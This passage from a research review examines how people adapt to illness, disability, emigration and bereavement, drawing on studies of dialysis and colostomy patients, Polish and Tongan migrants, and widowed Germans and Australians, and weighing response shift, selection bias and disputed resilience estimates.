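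*Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) measured people's moods as they happened. Haemodialysis filters the blood of people with kidney failure through a machine, usually for about three hours, three times a week. The researchers matched 49 patients with 49 healthy people of the same sex and race and similar age and education. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random moments, and they recorded the mood they had been in just before each beep. Afterwards they recalled the week and imagined their mood in other circumstances.

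| Average mood, from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant) | Dialysis patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Recalled after the week | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Imagined for a life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagined for a life without kidney disease | 1.16 | not asked |

The difference of 0.13 in recorded mood could easily be due to chance. The study would probably have detected a difference of 0.23, so if dialysis did lower people's moods, it probably didn't lower them by much. Healthy people expected mood to be about one point lower during a week on dialysis than during their own typical week. They also expected patients to feel bad on average, but the patients felt fairly good.

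The patients also made a mistake, overestimating how good their mood would be without kidney disease. They thought it would average 1.16, well above the 0.83 that healthy people recorded. So people can adapt to a condition without noticing how much, and living with it doesn't guarantee that they can judge well what their life would have been like without it.

Only 35% of the eligible patients agreed to take part, which would be a serious problem if the miserable ones had declined. Riis and colleagues gave a short questionnaire to many of those who refused and found a reassuring average mood of 0.74. But nobody had recorded the patients' moods before their kidneys failed, and they had been on dialysis for more than three years on average. The study shows that their moods were close to normal when they were surveyed, but not how bad the first months were.

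Chronic pain is an exception to outsiders' tendency to underestimate life with a disability or illness. *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy* (Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues, 2005) found that people with chronic pain rated it as worse than people without it did. Perhaps healthy people judge conditions by their outward signs, and so underestimate the hardship of pain and overestimate the hardship of using a wheelchair. The finding also counts against the idea that patients simply put a brave face on whatever condition they have.

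### Two readings of the paradox

Many disabled people object to calling this a paradox. If people who live with a condition say their lives are good, and this surprises people who have never had it, then the surprised people were obviously wrong. According to this disability-rights view, outsiders picture the impairment and forget the rest of the person's life. They also blame the body for problems that come from stairs, employers and money. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that a physical disability is a way of being different that doesn't by itself make someone worse off.

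The panel studies don't refute this, even though they find lasting drops in satisfaction. Everyone whom Oswald and Powdthavee counted as disabled had also stopped working, so their estimates combine the effects of impairment and of no longer working. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation*, a philosophical article, argues that adaptation depends partly on a person's social and physical environment. If so, the same injury could have very different effects in two cities. Stacherl and Sauzet tested one part of the environment and found that life satisfaction fell just as much among people who lived near plenty of doctors and hospitals. But access to healthcare is a small part of what disability campaigners have in mind.

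Sceptics worry about adapted preferences, where people who have lost options may stop wanting them and then report being content with a life that offers them less. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, note that the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum would judge people's lives by what they are able to do, which good moods can't replace. A government that judged policies only by people's moods might see little reason to prevent kidney failure.

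The sceptics can also point to how much of their remaining lives patients would give up to be well. A colostomy diverts the bowel through an opening in the abdomen, so that waste collects in a bag. Loewenstein and Ubel report that colostomy patients had moods similar to other people's. Yet when researchers asked them to imagine they had ten years to live, the typical patient would have given up 18 months to live the rest with a normal bowel. Many dialysis patients would give up more than half of their remaining years for working kidneys.

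Someone can be happy and still want very much to be rid of a stoma bag. Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that people care about things that measures of mood miss, such as meaning and having a range of options. One experiment supports them. Healthy people who first thought about how they had got over past events gave higher ratings to life with paraplegia or an amputation. But a similar exercise hardly changed how much life people said they would give up, or what risk of death they said they would accept, to avoid such a condition. So correcting people's forecasts of their well-being may not change decisions that rest on what they value.

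### What patients and former patients say

Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering colostomies?*, surveyed 195 people who had had a colostomy, 100 of whom had since had it reversed, and 567 members of the public. Although the former patients had lived both with and without a colostomy, they valued life with one much less than the current patients did. Their answers were close to those of people who had never had one.

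Smith and colleagues suggest that the former patients had forgotten how they felt and relied on a general theory of what colostomies do to people. This fits the finding that dialysis patients overestimated how much they would gain from good health. Another possible explanation is that current patients have a reason to accept the bag that former patients no longer have. A person considering the operation could get quite different advice from the two groups, and it would be hard to say whose was better.

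Expecting to recover may make it harder to adapt. *Happily Hopeless*, by Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues, followed 71 people for up to six months after a colostomy or a similar operation. Among the 30 whose operation was permanent, life satisfaction rose from 4.06 to 4.52 on a scale from 1 to 7. Among the 41 whose operation might be reversed, it fell from 4.44 to 3.95, although the decline could have been chance. The researchers think that people put off adjusting to a situation they expect to escape.

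The result could also reflect who was left in the analysis. Thirteen of the people with reversible operations had had the reversal by the six-month survey, and the analysis dropped their later scores. Those who remained were still waiting, some perhaps because of complications, and that could have lowered their mood. Only 33 people, 14 of them with reversible operations, gave answers at both the start and the end. In *Experiences and coping with the altered body image in digestive stoma patients*, an interview study, some people said that knowing their stoma was temporary helped them cope, while others had grown so used to the bag that they preferred to keep it.

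Although healthy people seem to underestimate how much people adapt to disability, people with new disabilities can be too optimistic about adapting. In two studies by Peeters, Smith and colleagues, newly disabled participants expected their well-being to improve significantly but reported little improvement.

### When the same score means something else

All of these comparisons assume that a rating of 7 means the same thing before and after an illness. If it doesn't, the person has changed how they understand or use the scale, which is called a response shift.

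Suppose Karim rates his quality of life at 7 out of 10. Then his kidneys fail, and a month into dialysis he rates it at 4. Two years later he is back at 7. He may feel as good as he did before, which would be real adaptation. But health researchers distinguish three other possibilities:

1. Recalibration. A 10 used to mean a week of hiking in the mountains, and now it means a week without nausea. Karim feels worse than he used to but gives the same number.
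2. Reprioritisation. His career used to count for most in his rating. Now his daughter does, and they get on well.
3. Reconceptualisation. He used to think of quality of life as being fit and busy, and now he includes whether he is at peace with himself.

Recalibration is a measurement problem because it hides a loss. Reprioritisation, however, is a change in Karim's values, so a forecaster who wants to know what he will care about should try to predict it. Studies that treat every response shift as error would discard this information.

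One common way to detect recalibration is to ask Karim, two years on, to rate his life before the illness again. Suppose he now gives it a 9, though he gave it a 7 at the time, and he rates his current life a 7. By his current standards, his life has become two points worse. His standards have also shifted by two points, so his rating hasn't changed. This method only works if he remembers his old life accurately. People with paralysis seem to remember their past as unusually happy, and dialysis patients overrate life without kidney disease, so Karim's 9 may be nostalgia. In that case, the method would indicate a loss and a recalibration when neither had happened.

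Researchers can avoid relying on memory by having patients and healthy people rate the same list of things. Loewenstein and Ubel describe a study in which people with diabetes or emphysema, and people without them, rated 26 other circumstances, including dandruff, a long commute and quadriplegia. The patients didn't rate these circumstances higher than healthy people did, as they would have if illness had made them give higher ratings in general. They also ranked their own illness as less bad, relative to the other circumstances, than healthy people did. Stretching a scale can't change the order of the items on it, so recalibration doesn't explain the difference in ranking, although a change in priorities might.

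Politeness doesn't seem to explain the high ratings either. In a telephone survey of people with Parkinson's disease, half thought they were speaking to their clinic, and half thought they were speaking to university researchers who knew nothing about their illness. Both groups reported the same average life satisfaction. Recalibration does happen. For example, older people judge their health against a lower standard of "perfect health" than young people do. But recalibration probably accounts for only part of the disability paradox. Loewenstein, Ubel or both took part in most of this research, including the dialysis and colostomy studies, which is one reason for caution. More work by other teams would help.

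### Evidence on changed values

Very few studies have measured people's values before and after they became disabled or ill. Lucas, Oswald and Powdthavee, and Stacherl and Sauzet used panels that tracked satisfaction, and the dialysis and colostomy studies measured moods, quality of life and trade-offs. If someone would give up 18 months of life to have a working bowel, it matters to them, but we can't tell from this whether it mattered more or less to them before the operation.

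Most of the available evidence comes from people's recollections. *Psychosocial effects and quality of life after stoma surgery*, a synthesis of interview studies, reports that some patients described the operation as a second chance and felt more grateful for life. They may well have changed, but former colostomy patients seem to misremember how they felt when they had the bag, and people probably find it no easier to remember how much they cared about ambition or family five years earlier. People also expect coming close to death to change their priorities, which could lead them to report a change that didn't happen.

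Under Schwartz's theory, a disability that rules out climbing should make people care less about stimulation, and one that costs them their income should make them care more about security. A panel study could test both predictions, but the researcher would have to be careful with the questionnaire. Someone who uses a wheelchair might say that an adventurous person is "not like me" because she can no longer do adventurous things, even if she longs to.

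The Dutch panel that Leijen and colleagues used has data on the same people's health and values, so the data for a first test may already exist. But there may be too few cases. The British panel included more than 10,000 adults, yet Oswald and Powdthavee had only 61 people with five years of answers around the start of a disability.

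## Moving to another country

Researchers have measured migrants' values both before and after a move, which they have rarely managed with people who become disabled or ill. They can find emigrants in advance because people planning to leave apply for visas and take language courses.

But most emigrants choose to go, so selection is a serious problem again. An emigrant who prizes independence as much as the new neighbours do may have come to prize it after years of living in the country, or may have already prized it before moving.

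### From Russia to Finland

Ingrian Finns are people of Finnish descent whose families lived in Russia for generations. Finland let them immigrate if they passed a language test, but many waited years for their turn, some as long as 15. Jan-Erik Lönnqvist, Inga Jasinskaja-Lahti and Markku Verkasalo measured the values of a group of them before and after the move, and published the results in *Personal values before and after migration* (2011).

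One change was that the migrants came to value security more. In *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions* (2014), Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues think this happened because the migrants felt less secure after moving, which fits Schwartz's theory that people who lack security value it more. The migrants had good reason to feel insecure, since most spoke only Russian at home, they had much more trouble finding work than other residents, and they met as much discrimination as ethnic Russians did. They don't seem to have picked the change up from the Finns because, as Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues point out, security isn't especially important to people in Finland.

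Ageing may have contributed, since the study followed only migrants and conservation values tend to rise with age, as Smallenbroek and colleagues found in Germany. The migrants may also have changed during the years they spent preparing to move to Finland, before they answered the first questionnaire. Bardi and colleagues add that nobody knows how much Finnish culture these families had kept in Russia, so it is hard to say how much their values initially differed from those of Finns.

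*Between two worlds* (2017) also points to hardship. It compared Jewish immigrants who had moved from Russia to Israel with people in both countries. On several values, including self-direction of thought and concern for others' welfare, the immigrants' scores lay outside the range between the two populations. If they had simply swapped Russian values for Israeli ones, their scores should have fallen within that range. The researchers attribute the out-of-range scores to the stress of adjusting and the need to get by.

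If insecurity is the cause, migrants should value security less again once they have jobs and friends. A forecaster would then have to predict how a migrant's life will go, and knowing what Finns value wouldn't help much.

The same project also tracked well-being, as reported in *The mixed blessings of migration* (Lönnqvist, Leikas and colleagues, 2015). The study began with 225 people at Finnish language courses in Russia and reached 155 of them half a year after the move, 133 after two years and 85 after three. Life satisfaction rose after the move and then levelled off, while self-esteem fell. The later figures may overstate well-being, because 62% of the original group had dropped out by the end and unhappy migrants may have been more likely to stop answering or go home.

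### Choosing a country or being changed by it

In *Value Adaptation Among Intra-European Migrants*, Rudnev (2014) found that migrants' values are related to both their country of birth and their country of residence. He concludes that values are very likely to change after emigration. But he measured each person only once, so his results would look much the same if people had moved to countries that already matched their values.

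Bardi and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by following people who had chosen one of three changes: joining the police, starting a degree, or moving from Poland to Britain. The students give the clearest example of selection. First-year psychology students cared less about power than business students did, and more about other people's welfare. The researchers then found the same differences among 107 people who were fairly or completely sure that they would study one of the two subjects, but wouldn't start for another 8 to 11 months. Over three years of study, neither group moved any further towards the values that suited its subject.

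For the migration study, Bardi and colleagues recruited 418 Poles within three months of their arrival in Britain and questioned them again after 9 and 18 months. They analysed the 151 who stayed in Britain and answered all three times, and compared them with European Social Survey respondents of similar age in both countries. On arrival, the migrants already cared more about self-direction and stimulation than people in Poland, and less about power, security, conformity and tradition. All six differences were in the direction of British values.

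Only two of the ten values then changed significantly. A negative score means that a value matters less to people than their values do on average.

| Value | People in Poland | Migrants on arrival | Migrants after 18 months | People in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Power | −0.67 | −1.39 | −1.08 | −0.93 |

Each change is about 0.3 standard deviations, and ageing can't explain them. At the pace seen in Dutch adults, values would drift by about 0.03 standard deviations in 18 months. In Smallenbroek and colleagues' national panel, openness to change and self-enhancement both fell with age, whereas the Poles came to value self-direction and power more.

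It is less clear that the migrants were becoming more British. Their self-direction was close to the British level when they arrived and then rose past it. Bardi and colleagues suggest that they may have been trying too hard to fit in, or that Britain gave them more chances to live independently, which made independence matter more to them. Power started below both the British and Polish levels, so its rise brought it closer to both. Perhaps people who have just arrived in a country care unusually little about status, and their scores were returning to normal.

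Bardi and colleagues' best evidence that the migrants adapted to Britain comes from a measure of the overall difference between two groups across all ten values. The gap between migrants and Britons shrank from 0.31 on arrival to 0.16 after 18 months. But by the same kind of measure, people in Poland differed from Britons by only 0.21. The new arrivals were therefore further from British values overall than people who had stayed in Poland, which is some evidence against the idea that they had picked a country to match their values. Some of the gap may come from the surveys, since the migrants were volunteers who answered online.

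The migrants' values may also have changed quickly in the weeks before the first questionnaire. Data from prospective students make such an early change unlikely for degrees, but nobody surveyed the Polish migrants before they left. At least 40 of the original migrants had returned to Poland by the end of the study, so the results describe people who found Britain tolerable enough to stay.

Bardi and colleagues found no sign that police recruits' values changed to suit the job, and think migrants differ because migration affects more of a person's life. An independent-minded police officer can follow orders at work and still act independently outside it. A migrant has a new job, new friends, a new language and a new health service, so fewer parts of life still allow them to live by their old values. This explanation is plausible, and an earlier study by Bardi and other colleagues found that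 people's values changed more when more had changed in their lives. But three transitions are very few to base a rule on, especially when they involved different people and different values.

The Ingrian Finns' values shifted towards security and the Poles' towards self-direction. These values are on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle, so averaging the two groups could hide both changes. Pop and David, whose meta-analysis includes emigration, tested whether values change after life events but did not predict the direction of change.

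### A ballot for places in New Zealand

Selection also makes it hard to learn whether emigrating improves people's well-being. Restless or unhappy people may be keener to leave, and might be just as unhappy somewhere else. Comparing migrants with people who stayed would then make emigration look harmful. Ambitious and healthy people may also be keener to leave, which would make emigration look better for well-being than it is.

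In 2002, New Zealand began letting 250 Tongans a year settle there through a ballot. In the first four years, a random draw picked about one applicant in 13. Winners and losers all wanted to leave, so in a large enough group they should be equally restless, ambitious and healthy on average. Researchers can therefore use the losers to estimate how the winners' lives would have gone in Tonga.

Winners still had to find a job in New Zealand within six months, and 15% of the winners surveyed hadn't moved. Dropping them would bring back selection bias, because people who find jobs differ from people who don't. Stillman, Gibson and colleagues (2012), in *Miserable Migrants?*, instead compared all the winners with all the losers and scaled up the difference. Suppose the winners score 1.7 points higher on average and 85% of them moved. If winning had no effect on those who stayed, the movers must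 have gained an average of 2 points (1.7 ÷ 0.85).

The researchers interviewed 101 migrant households in 2005, when the migrants had been in New Zealand for 11 months on average, and 124 households of losing applicants in Tonga. About three years later, they found 89 of the migrant households and 75 of the losing applicants' households again. The table shows the losing applicants' averages and the estimated effects of moving. Estimates in brackets can't be distinguished from zero.

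| Outcome | Losers, 2005 | Effect after about 11 months | Losers, 2008 | Effect after nearly four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly wage, in New Zealand dollars | 117 | +321 | 105 | +406 |
| Happiness, 1 to 5 | 4.14 | (−0.13) | 4.33 | −0.67 |
| Other mental health, 4 to 20 | 15.03 | +1.78 | 12.54 | +3.17 |
| Place on a ladder from poorest to richest, 1 to 10 | not asked | not asked | 6.13 | (+0.04) |
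| Place on a ladder of respect, 1 to 10 | not asked | not asked | 6.76 | −0.94 |

The winners in the sample were more likely than the losers to have had a job before the move, so the draw hadn't balanced the two groups perfectly. Adjusting for this and other differences had little effect on the results.

The migrants earned several times as much as they would have in Tonga, and their mental health was better, but by the fourth year they were less happy. The researchers measured happiness with one question, about how much of the past month the person had been "a happy person". The other mental-health questions were about how often people felt calm, cheerful, downhearted or nervous. Oddly, the migrants were happy less often yet did better on a set of questions that includes cheerfulness. Perhaps "a happy person" sounds more like a judgment of one's life than a description of a mood. The researchers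 didn't ask about life satisfaction, which might have helped to settle this.

The gain in mental health grew between the two surveys even though the migrants' mental health seems to have worsened. The losers' average fell by about 2.5 points. Adding the estimated effects to the losers' averages suggests that the migrants' average also fell, from about 16.8 to 15.7, which is less than it would have fallen in Tonga.

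Stillman and colleagues consider whether people become unhappy when they compare themselves with richer neighbours. Many of the migrants had been teachers, nurses or public servants, with earnings around the 73rd percentile in Tonga. In New Zealand they became cleaners, labourers and farmhands, earning about three-quarters of the median wage. This change could easily explain the loss of respect. But migrants who ranked higher in earnings among Pacific Islanders in New Zealand weren't noticeably happier than those who ranked lower, so the explanation remains unproven for happiness. That comparison is a weak test because it included only about 85 migrants.

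The ladder questions raise the problem of response shift again. The migrants thought they had climbed about 0.7 steps towards the richest since leaving Tonga, but on average they put themselves on the same step as the losers who were still in Tonga. Stillman and colleagues suspect that the migrants had lowered their rating of their old lives, which looked poorer from New Zealand. If so, asking emigrants whether they are better off than before gives a different answer from comparing them with people who stayed, even when everyone answers honestly.

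The lottery's losers had wanted to leave and couldn't, so their disappointment complicates the comparison with the winners, as it did in the IVF study. The problem is probably smaller in Tonga, because someone with a one-in-13 chance expects to lose and can enter again the next year.

Only one of the surveyed migrants moved back to Tonga in the first four years, and the others thought they were very unlikely to return in the next five. A parent may stay for the children's schooling without fully endorsing the move. Still, even a correct forecast of lower happiness would have been a poor guide to whether these people would want their old lives back.

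### Ten years later

In *The Long-Term Impacts of International Migration*, Gibson, McKenzie and colleagues surveyed applicants again about a decade after the ballots. The migrants were earning NZ$340 a week more than they would have otherwise, a gain of 271%, compared with 263% in the first year. The benefit to mental health was less than half as large as after one year. Their place on the ladder from poorest to richest was still no higher than that of applicants who had lost the ballot. The researchers combined the happiness question with the other four, so their results don't show whether the loss of happiness lasted.

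In *The Long-Term Impact of International Migration on Economic Decision-Making*, Gibson, McKenzie and colleagues (2016) didn't use Schwartz's questionnaire, but they did measure some attitudes related to values. They asked 385 applicants about their willingness to take risks, their patience, and beliefs such as whether people can succeed on their own. Some applicants also chose between gambles for real money. After an average of nine years in a richer and much more market-oriented country, the migrants didn't differ significantly from the applicants who lost the visa lottery on any of these measures, or on all of them combined.

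The Tongan study is the best evidence in the field that a move can transform people's circumstances without changing the people themselves. It doesn't contradict the Polish results, because willingness to gamble and the importance of independence are different things. Values may also shift in the first year or two and then return. But unlike the Tongan study, the Polish one has no proper comparison group, so a forecaster should be wary of assuming that the changes it found would last or would appear in other migrants. The obvious next step is to give a values questionnaire to the applicants in a ballot like the Tongan one, before the draw and for several years after it.

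### What emigrants expect

McKenzie, Gibson and Stillman (2013), in *A land of milk and honey with streets paved with gold*, asked would-be emigrants from Tonga to predict their earnings in New Zealand, and compared the predictions with what migrants actually earned. Women's predictions were about right, but men underestimated what they would earn, seemingly in part because their relatives abroad gave them inaccurate information and in part because they relied on the experience of older migrants.

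On average, the men who became less happy were likely to earn more than they had expected, so the decline probably didn't come from overestimating their income. It is much harder to predict how life on an income will feel than to predict the income itself.

In *Does Living in California Make People Happy?* (1998), the psychologists David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman asked students in the American Midwest and Southern California to rate either their own satisfaction with life or that of a similar student in one of the two regions. Students in both regions were equally satisfied. But when they rated someone else, both groups expected the Californian to be more satisfied, mostly because of the weather and the cultural life.

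Schkade and Kahneman call this a focusing illusion, in which people exaggerate how much something matters to overall happiness while they are thinking about it. A student in Ohio who pictures life in California thinks of sunshine because that is the obvious difference, but a student who lives there spends most of the day thinking about exams, friends and money, which are much the same in Ohio. Students can be right about the weather and still make this mistake by giving it too much weight. The focusing illusion is one possible source of impact bias, the broader tendency to overestimate how strongly and how long an event will affect one's feelings.

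The California study compared residents of two regions and didn't follow anyone who moved. It shows that people expected a difference that wasn't there, but it doesn't show that moving to California has no effect on a particular person. Someone who hates the cold may gain a lot. The two regions also share a language and a government and have similar incomes, so we can't infer much from the result about moving from Tonga to New Zealand, where a migrant's daily life changes almost completely.

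Still, a would-be emigrant comparing salaries could use the idea by also asking what an ordinary Tuesday would be like in each country, including the commute, who would be at dinner, and whether the neighbours would respect their job. The Tongan results suggest that such things can matter a great deal, since the migrants lost happiness and respect while their wages multiplied.

### Moves that people don't choose

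The migrants in these studies chose to leave, though some had more freedom than others; 19% of the Poles, for example, had been unemployed before they left. Refugees often have little say in when they leave or where they end up, so there is less reason to expect their values to suit the new country when they arrive. If Bardi and colleagues are right that people's values change more when more of their life changes and their old values don't fit, refugees' values should change more than the Poles' did. Refugees who have fled danger should also come to care more about security.

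Gibson and colleagues contrast the Tongans' stable preferences with studies in which natural disasters, violence or financial losses changed people's patience or appetite for risk. They suggest that changes people choose may be less likely to alter their preferences. But they note that the research on disasters and violence is inconsistent, and that many of those studies lacked a good control group. The hypothesis that chosen moves affect preferences less than forced ones is reasonable but has hardly been tested.

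Testing this on refugees would be difficult, because researchers rarely get to question them before they flee. Researchers could find the Ingrian Finns in language classes in Russia, and the Tongans through their application forms. Asking refugees later what they used to value would mean relying on their memories. A model trained on people who applied to emigrate would therefore have little basis for predicting how a refugee's values will change.

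## Losing a partner or a close relative

Hardly anyone chooses to lose a partner, so a forecast of how the loss will affect them could help people prepare but not decide whether to go through it. For example, a good forecast might help a 67-year-old woman whose husband has advanced heart failure decide whether to move nearer her daughter or keep her part-time job. It might also help her husband's doctors decide whether someone should check on her after he dies.

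As with disability, selection is less of a problem than in studies of parents or emigrants. In the German panel, people who later lost a spouse started out about as satisfied as everyone else. But anticipation is a serious problem because many deaths follow a long illness.

### The fall and the recovery

Lucas, Clark and colleagues (2003), in *Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness*, followed 513 Germans who lost a spouse during 15 yearly surveys and didn't remarry. In the year before the death, their life satisfaction was already 0.54 points below its earlier level on a 0-to-10 scale. In the first year after the death, it was 0.94 points below. The gap then shrank by roughly 0.1 points a year and was smallest, at 0.15 points, around the eighth year.

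Five years later, the same four researchers reached a more cheerful conclusion with 20 years of data. In *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, Clark, Diener and colleagues estimated the effect year by year for 377 widows and 123 widowers in western Germany. Estimates in brackets can't be distinguished from zero.

| Time | Widows | Widowers |
|---|---|---|
| Year before the death | −0.53 | (−0.14) |
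| First year after | −1.02 | −1.02 |
| Second year | −0.32 | (−0.21) |
| Third year | (0.00) | (−0.27) |
| Fourth year | (+0.10) | (−0.09) |
| Fifth year | (+0.16) | (+0.09) |
| Later years | +0.32 | +0.31 |

Clark and colleagues call this full adaptation. The two studies probably disagree partly because they use different baselines. The 2003 study left the year before the death out of its baseline, but the later study seems to include it when estimating effects for the years after a death, so people need to recover less to count as fully adapted.

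The 2008 regression also has a separate term for being married, so a zero in the table appears to mean that a widow was as satisfied as if she had never married. In the one regression that Clark and colleagues print in full, being married raises predicted satisfaction by nearly 0.2 points. If the same is true here, widows in their third year were still about 0.2 points below their married level, and only those widowed for longer had risen above it.

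The table may also explain why Lucas and colleagues found that women's satisfaction fell about a third of a point further than men's in the period around the death. In the later data, women's and men's satisfaction fell equally in the first year, but women's fell further in the year before. Perhaps wives do more of the nursing, though with so few widowers the difference could be due to chance.

In *Population- and Individual-Level Changes in Life Satisfaction Surrounding Major Life Stressors*, Doré and Bolger estimated the shape of the curve from 28 years of data from the same panel, including about 1,200 widowed people. Satisfaction fell by 1.14 points, recovered by 0.88 points (about three-quarters of the loss) within four years, and then levelled off below where it had started. This is probably the best single estimate for someone like Ruth.

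Some of that recovery may come from new relationships. Lucas and colleagues excluded people who remarried, but not those who found a partner without marrying. According to Replication Index, 18% of the widowed people in the German panel had a partner in 2008, and people with partners were about half a point more satisfied than people without. If a new partner raises a widowed person's satisfaction by that much, the average for all widowed people would be about 0.09 points higher as a result. A widow who doesn't want another relationship can therefore expect slightly less recovery than the curve shows.

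### The spread around the average

From the second year after the death onwards, people in the 2003 study were on average 0.40 points less satisfied than before it, with a standard deviation of about 1 point. If these changes follow a bell curve, roughly a third of people ended up more satisfied than before the death, and more than a quarter ended up over a point less satisfied.

Much of this spread may not come from differences in how people react to bereavement, because health, work and family circumstances change over several years whether or not anyone dies. People who got married in the same study also varied in their long-term change, with a standard deviation of 0.98. Researchers would need a comparison group of people who stayed married to find out how much of the spread is due to bereavement.

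The average curve is a poor guide to one person's ratings. Across widowhood, divorce and unemployment, Doré and Bolger found that a single curve for everyone explained less than 3% of the variance in life satisfaction. Allowing each person their own usual level raised this to about 44%, and allowing each person their own curve raised it to about 58%. The 58% figure doesn't measure forecasting accuracy, because Doré and Bolger fitted the curves to answers people had already given. The increase from 3% to 44% is more useful, because it means that knowing how satisfied Ruth usually is helps far more in predicting her satisfaction at 72 than knowing that her husband will have died.

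### How many people are resilient?

Psychologists who study bereavement often use "resilience" to mean staying well, or nearly so, throughout a loss. Bonanno, Wortman and colleagues (2002) studied 205 people several years before their spouse died and again 6 and 18 months afterwards. They identified five patterns: resilience, common grief, chronic grief, chronic depression and improvement during bereavement. Resilience was the most frequent pattern, while common grief, in which people suffer and then recover, was relatively rare.

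The interviews before the death were essential for distinguishing long-standing depression from a reaction to the loss. Eighteen months after the funeral, a widower who has been depressed for a decade may look just like one who was devastated by his wife's death, but the two probably need different help.

Mancini, Bonanno and Clark (2011), in *Stepping Off the Hedonic Treadmill*, applied a growth mixture model to 464 widowed people in the German panel. This kind of model assumes that the population contains several hidden groups, and it estimates each group's typical path and who belongs to it. The largest group, 58.7% of people, was resilient, with fairly stable satisfaction. Another 21.3% fell sharply and then began to recover, 14.6% had been dissatisfied all along, and 5.4% became more satisfied around the time of the death.

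Many other researchers have reported similar proportions. *A systematic review of individual, social, and societal resilience factors* reports that, on average, about 66% of people were resilient across studies of major stressors. But most of these studies use the same family of models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Frank Infurna and Suniya Luthar, psychologists at Arizona State University, challenged the models in 2016. According to *Natural resilience to major life stressors not as common as thought*, an article from their university's news service, ASU News, the earlier analyses assumed that everyone within a group changed in the same way and that satisfaction varied around its path by the same amount in every group. When Infurna and Luthar dropped both assumptions, the share of people classed as resilient fell from 59% to 47% for widowhood and from 72% to 36% for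 divorce, according to *Resilience is not common*, a blog post by the clinic Personal Psychology.

A small invented example shows how this can happen. Ten people lose a partner, and their satisfaction falls by these amounts:

0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.6, 2.0 and 2.5 points.

The average fall is 0.9 points. Suppose a model has two groups, one whose members all fall by 0 and one whose members all fall by 2, and treats any deviation as noise of the same size in both groups. It assigns each person to the nearer group, so the seven in ten people who fell by less than a point count as resilient.

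If the groups can differ in how varied they are, members of the stable group typically stray from 0 by only 0.2 points, while members of the other group typically stray from 2 by 0.8. Someone who fell by 0.6 is now three times the stable group's typical distance from 0, but less than twice the other group's typical distance from 2, so the model moves her to the other group. It also moves the people who fell by 0.8 and 0.9, and the resilient share drops from 70% to 40% even though nobody's answers have changed.

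In *It's Not So Easy to Make Resilience Go Away*, Galatzer-Levy and Bonanno (2016) objected that Infurna and Luthar had used different years, different people and more interviews from before the event. Some of the fall from 59% to 47% may therefore be due to these differences rather than to the assumptions. They also pointed out that the new models sorted people less clearly. The "resilient" and "recovering" paths overlapped so much that Infurna and Luthar themselves doubted the two paths were distinct.

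Galatzer-Levy and Bonanno treat this overlap as a flaw in the new models, but it could also reflect how widowed people really differ. When Doré and Bolger looked for separate groups in the individual curves, they found a continuous spread. If they are right, the share of widows who count as resilient depends on where someone draws the line, just as the share of adults who count as tall does. Their test isn't conclusive, because they reduced each curve to three numbers and could have missed groups that differ in some other way.

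Galatzer-Levy and Bonanno also object that the new models leave no room for people who suffer lasting damage, which they find implausible. That is a fair point, but Mancini and colleagues' four groups don't include one for lasting grief either. People with lasting grief are most likely to be in the group that fell sharply and began to recover. By the study's own estimates, this group was still about 1.7 points below its starting level four years after the death, so the word "recovery" overstates its improvement.

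### Counting more than life satisfaction

The share of people classed as resilient depends even more on the outcome measured than on the model used. *The Multidimensional Nature of Resilience to Spousal Loss* (2017), also by Infurna and Luthar, used five measures of well-being and health for 421 Australians who lost a spouse, at an average age of 69. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 66% were resilient in life satisfaction but only 19% in negative feelings. Across the five measures, 8% were resilient on all and 20% on none.

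So a writer could accurately report, from the same 421 people, either that two-thirds of widowed people are resilient or that fewer than one in ten are.

Requiring resilience on every measure is a harsh standard, since each extra questionnaire gives people another chance to fail. Some would fail even in an ordinary year, particularly at 69, when health often declines anyway. But the gap between 66% and 19% involves only two measures, and it matters for Ruth because she can't learn much about her day-to-day feelings from a forecast that her life satisfaction will hold up.

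### Does loss change people's priorities?

Many bereaved people say that their loss taught them what matters. Psychologists call this post-traumatic growth, and usually measure it by asking people how much they have changed because of the event. As with serious illness, the answers depend on how well people remember what they used to care about.

In 2009, Patricia Frazier and colleagues tested such reports with students who had filled in questionnaires before and after a traumatic event. The growth the students reported was mostly unrelated to the change in their answers. Few of them had probably lost a spouse, but there is no obvious reason why widowed people would remember their past selves more accurately.

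*Do stressful life events impact long-term well-being?* also looked for measured growth, by comparing people who had gone through interpersonal trauma, a job loss or a birth with similar people who hadn't, over one year. The groups didn't differ in how their life satisfaction, self-esteem, sense of belonging, sense of meaning or gratitude changed. This is only weak evidence against large gains in meaning or gratitude. The study also found no effect of job loss on life satisfaction, whereas Doré and Bolger found a fall of 0.82 points when Germans became unemployed. Since the study didn't detect the harm of losing a job, it could easily have missed some growth too.

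Perhaps growth depends on how a person sees the event. One man may regard his wife's death as a release after years of pain, and another as proof that the world is unjust. In *The Perception of Major Life Events*, Hähner (2023) examined whether such perceptions explain why people's personality traits change in different ways, using nine characteristics, including how predictable and how challenging the event seemed. He found some small associations in a sample of 433 young adults. He then studied 1,069 people who had recently gone through a negative event such as a bereavement or a breakup, and found no significant effects of perception or of the other personal and environmental factors he tested. He concludes that these factors are irrelevant or that their effects are very small.

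People's perceptions of an event also shift over time. Among 619 young adults questioned five times in a year, events came to seem less extraordinary but more likely to have changed the person's view of the world. This could help explain reports of growth, because the belief that an event was life-changing can strengthen without any matching change in the person. Perceptions are also of limited use to a forecaster, because Ruth can't say how she sees her husband's death until it has happened, and her answer a month later may differ from her answer a year later.

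The widowhood studies described here measured traits and well-being, not personal values. Schwartz's theory suggests that a widow who loses her husband's pension should care more about security. The effect on benevolence is harder to predict, because she has lost the person whose welfare concerned her most but may turn towards her children and friends.

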